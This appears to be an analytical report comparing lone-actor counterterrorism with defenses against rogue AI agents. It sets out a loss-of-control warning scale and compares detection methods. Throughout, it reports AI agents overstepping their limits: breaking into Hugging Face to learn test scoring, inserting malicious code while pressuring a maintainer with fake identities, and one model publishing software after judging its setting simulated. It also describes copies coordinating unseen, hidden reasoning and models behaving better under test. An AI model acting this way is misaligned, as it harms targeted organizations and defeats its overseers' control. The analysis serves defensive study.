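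Several interviewees doubted that such agents were an immediate threat. A software engineer said that models running on computers costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push more users toward cloud companies. But agents do not have to run on home computers. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the downloadable model that copied itself abroad ran on powerful processors, though the researchers had supplied them.

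### Warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a public scale for the danger, modeled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. The scale's seven indicators are scheming, deception, manipulation, acquiring resources without permission, self-preservation, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behavior.

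| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across real incidents; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; concealment; measurable harm |
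| 5 | Control has broken down, corrective measures fail, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

In February they took no position on the current level. In August the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. These were the Hugging Face attack, the incidents in Anthropic's test runs, and an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. In the last of these, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who recognized the attempt and refused the code.

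Level 2 looks low by the scale's wording. The think tank found three indicators in the British case: deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission. One criterion for Level 3 is two indicators in the same system, and one for Level 4 is three in a single case. The scale does not make clear how many criteria a case must meet, so careful readers could assign the same case different levels.

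A more basic limit is that the scale rises only when people notice incidents, so an agent acting alone and undetected would not raise it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 such systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

### Where the comparison with people fails

An AI agent has no family or former partner to confide in, but it may write down its plans as it works. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the setting was simulated and went ahead. Such a record is more specific than most human leakage, and obtaining it doesn't depend on a relative's willingness to report a loved one.

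Catching an agent through its recorded reasoning depends on someone reading it in time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the summer's incidents. A developer also has these records only while the agent runs on its systems. If the agent moves to someone else's machine, that machine's owner may hold the logs without knowing to check them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite experiments in which models concealed their reasoning, so the logs may not show what an agent is doing.

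A developer can put an agent through the same situation a thousand times before releasing it, which nobody can do with a person. The tests also record every occasion when the same signs led to nothing, and inquiries into human attacks lack such a record. Testing can still miss rare behavior. Anthropic's review found unauthorized access in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who ran 1,000 tests would have had only a 4% chance of seeing it. The rate could be higher or lower elsewhere, since these cases also required a mistaken internet connection. Some models also behave better when they detect a test, which is one reason Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want monitoring to continue after release.

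Agents also work faster than people. Shorter plots were harder to stop in Edward Kaplan's first model of undercover work, and an AI agent might do in hours what takes a human plotter months. Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did to detect and reconstruct the July intrusion. Speed is therefore a bigger problem when the defenders' next step needs a human decision, such as a court order or an agreement between two companies to compare evidence.

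An AI agent's motive is also harder to infer. When investigators find a new terrorist cell, they can get some idea of its likely targets from its politics. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees compared a rogue agent to an alien invasion because analysts would have no such background to draw on. The comparison is too strong for an agent still working on an assignment, since its instructions are good evidence of its goal, but it fits better once the agent has left the people who gave it the assignment.

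The largest difference is scale. A lone attacker can be in only one place at a time, and his plot ends when police arrest him. An agent that can copy itself has neither limit. Suppose there are ten copies, each with the 64% chance of detection from the earlier example. If detections are independent, defenders will almost certainly find at least one copy, but they have only about a 1% chance of finding all ten. Any copy they miss could make more, so the number will fall only if defenders remove copies faster than the remaining ones multiply.

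### Copies that act alike without talking

Copies of an AI agent might not need to exchange messages to work together. If each would make the same choice in the same situation, they can coordinate without sending anything that could be intercepted.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can coordinate without communicating. In the game it used, two players each choose an answer from a list, and both win if their answers match. People do much better than chance because some answers stand out. More than 20 models also did much better than chance, and they often matched or beat people. They did worse when the obvious answer depended on cultural knowledge, and giving one model more time to reason did not help. Models from the same family coordinated better because their answers varied less.

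Similar agents may cooperate even when their interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes models as usually choosing betrayal, but finds that signals of similarity can lead them to cooperate. This makes some sense, because if two agents use the same model to decide, one agent's choice is evidence of what the other will choose.

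Choosing among a few fixed options in these games is much simpler than carrying out an attack. Matching choices also can't replace everything that messages do. Copies may independently pick the same target, but if one discovers a password, the others won't know it unless they find it too or it tells them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their channel to share such discoveries. Copies that never communicate would therefore be more like a wave of lone attackers with the same manifesto than like an organization.

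Defenders can also benefit when agents act alike. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail at the same moment without influencing one another. In a forecasting experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents that used the same model made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Agents built on different models may also fail together, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

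If a mistake exposes one copy, defenders can look for the same mistake in the others. In the example of ten copies, perfect similarity would raise the chance of finding them all from about 1% to 64%, but it would also raise the chance of finding none from almost zero to 36%. It is uncertain how similar real copies would be. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that agents increasingly write new software for each task, which would leave defenders with less of a common pattern to search for.

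### Counterparts of the other defenses

The defenses that work against lone actors without relying on links between plotters all have AI counterparts.

| Defense against people | Counterpart for AI agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Repairing software flaws and restricting passwords | An agent can try many other targets |
| Tips | Incident reports | Nobody has to investigate them |
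| Behavioral threat assessment | Detecting unusual behavior | False positives |
| Gun licensing | Identity checks on customers who rent computing power | Stolen machines need no license |

Hardened software, like a physical barrier, works regardless of who the attacker is. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, repaired the flaws and reported the attack to the police. A developer can also send the same repair to every user at once, which is an advantage over concrete barriers. But displacement is a greater danger with software, because an agent can search thousands of machines for an unrepaired flaw, whereas a gunman who meets a locked door can turn only to targets within reach.

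Incident reports about AI agents serve the same purpose as tips about lone actors. The open-source maintainer who refused the malicious code was in much the same position as the chemical supplier who reported Khalid Aldawsari. Public databases already collect reports about AI, but no government or company has committed to investigating them. People who deal with an agent may also mistake it for a person. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that corporate security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop it. That is sensible during an attack, but it means nobody knows what share of attacks involve AI.

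Experts disagree about behavior-based detection. An engineer who had worked in security operations said of years of attempts to flag unusual activity automatically, "we never really succeeded at that", and found that human-written descriptions of known attacks worked better. An AI safety researcher considered behavior-based detection the best available way to find a threat nobody has seen before. Both can be right, because people can only write descriptions of attacks that have already happened. A month after the study appeared, Hugging Face's system did flag the July intrusion.

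Three of the interviewees suggested a way to tell an agent from a human attacker. A human does the minimum, while an agent may do far more than its goal requires or apply great skill to something trivial. Breaking into Hugging Face to learn how a test would be scored fits the second description well. But Hugging Face could see only the skill, because it did not know who the intruder was or what it wanted. This sign would therefore have been more useful to OpenAI than to Hugging Face.

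### How long intercepting coordination will stay useful

Even if a lone agent could escape them, defenses that look for coordination would still catch others. Companies increasingly deploy agents that deal with other organizations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that these interactions can cause failures that no single organization's controls can address. To anticipate such failures, someone has to monitor what passes between the agents.

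Forcing agents to work alone also makes them less capable, if Wijk and colleagues are right that the Hugging Face group achieved more than single agents could have. Similarly, counterterrorism broke up organizations and left the lone attackers, who kill fewer people on average.

This advantage may be temporary, because single agents are improving quickly. A later model may do alone what took hundreds of agents in July 2026, and it would not need to send the messages that give a group away. Monitoring the companies that run frontier models could stop being useful even sooner. In July 2026, experts told Axios that freely available models would, within months, match what OpenAI's had done (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Removing those models' safeguards is "trivial", according to Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. Bollinger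 and colleagues cite a study in which models modified in this way complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

The most capable agents may continue to depend on large data centers, even as freely available models bring last year's abilities to private machines. Developers now improve results partly by letting a model reason for longer, which takes more computing power every time it runs.

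The disagreement is about whether an agent needs the best model to do serious harm or only a good enough one. It may need the best model to attack a well-defended target that keeps improving its software, and watching providers would then remain useful. But many organizations are much easier to break into, and watching providers will stop helping them once a downloadable model is good enough, however far ahead the best models are by then. Watching for messages between agents should remain useful for longer, because agents can gain from sharing discoveries no matter who runs the model. But a developer can read those messages only on its own systems. If the agents run on private machines, outsiders may see only connections between computers.
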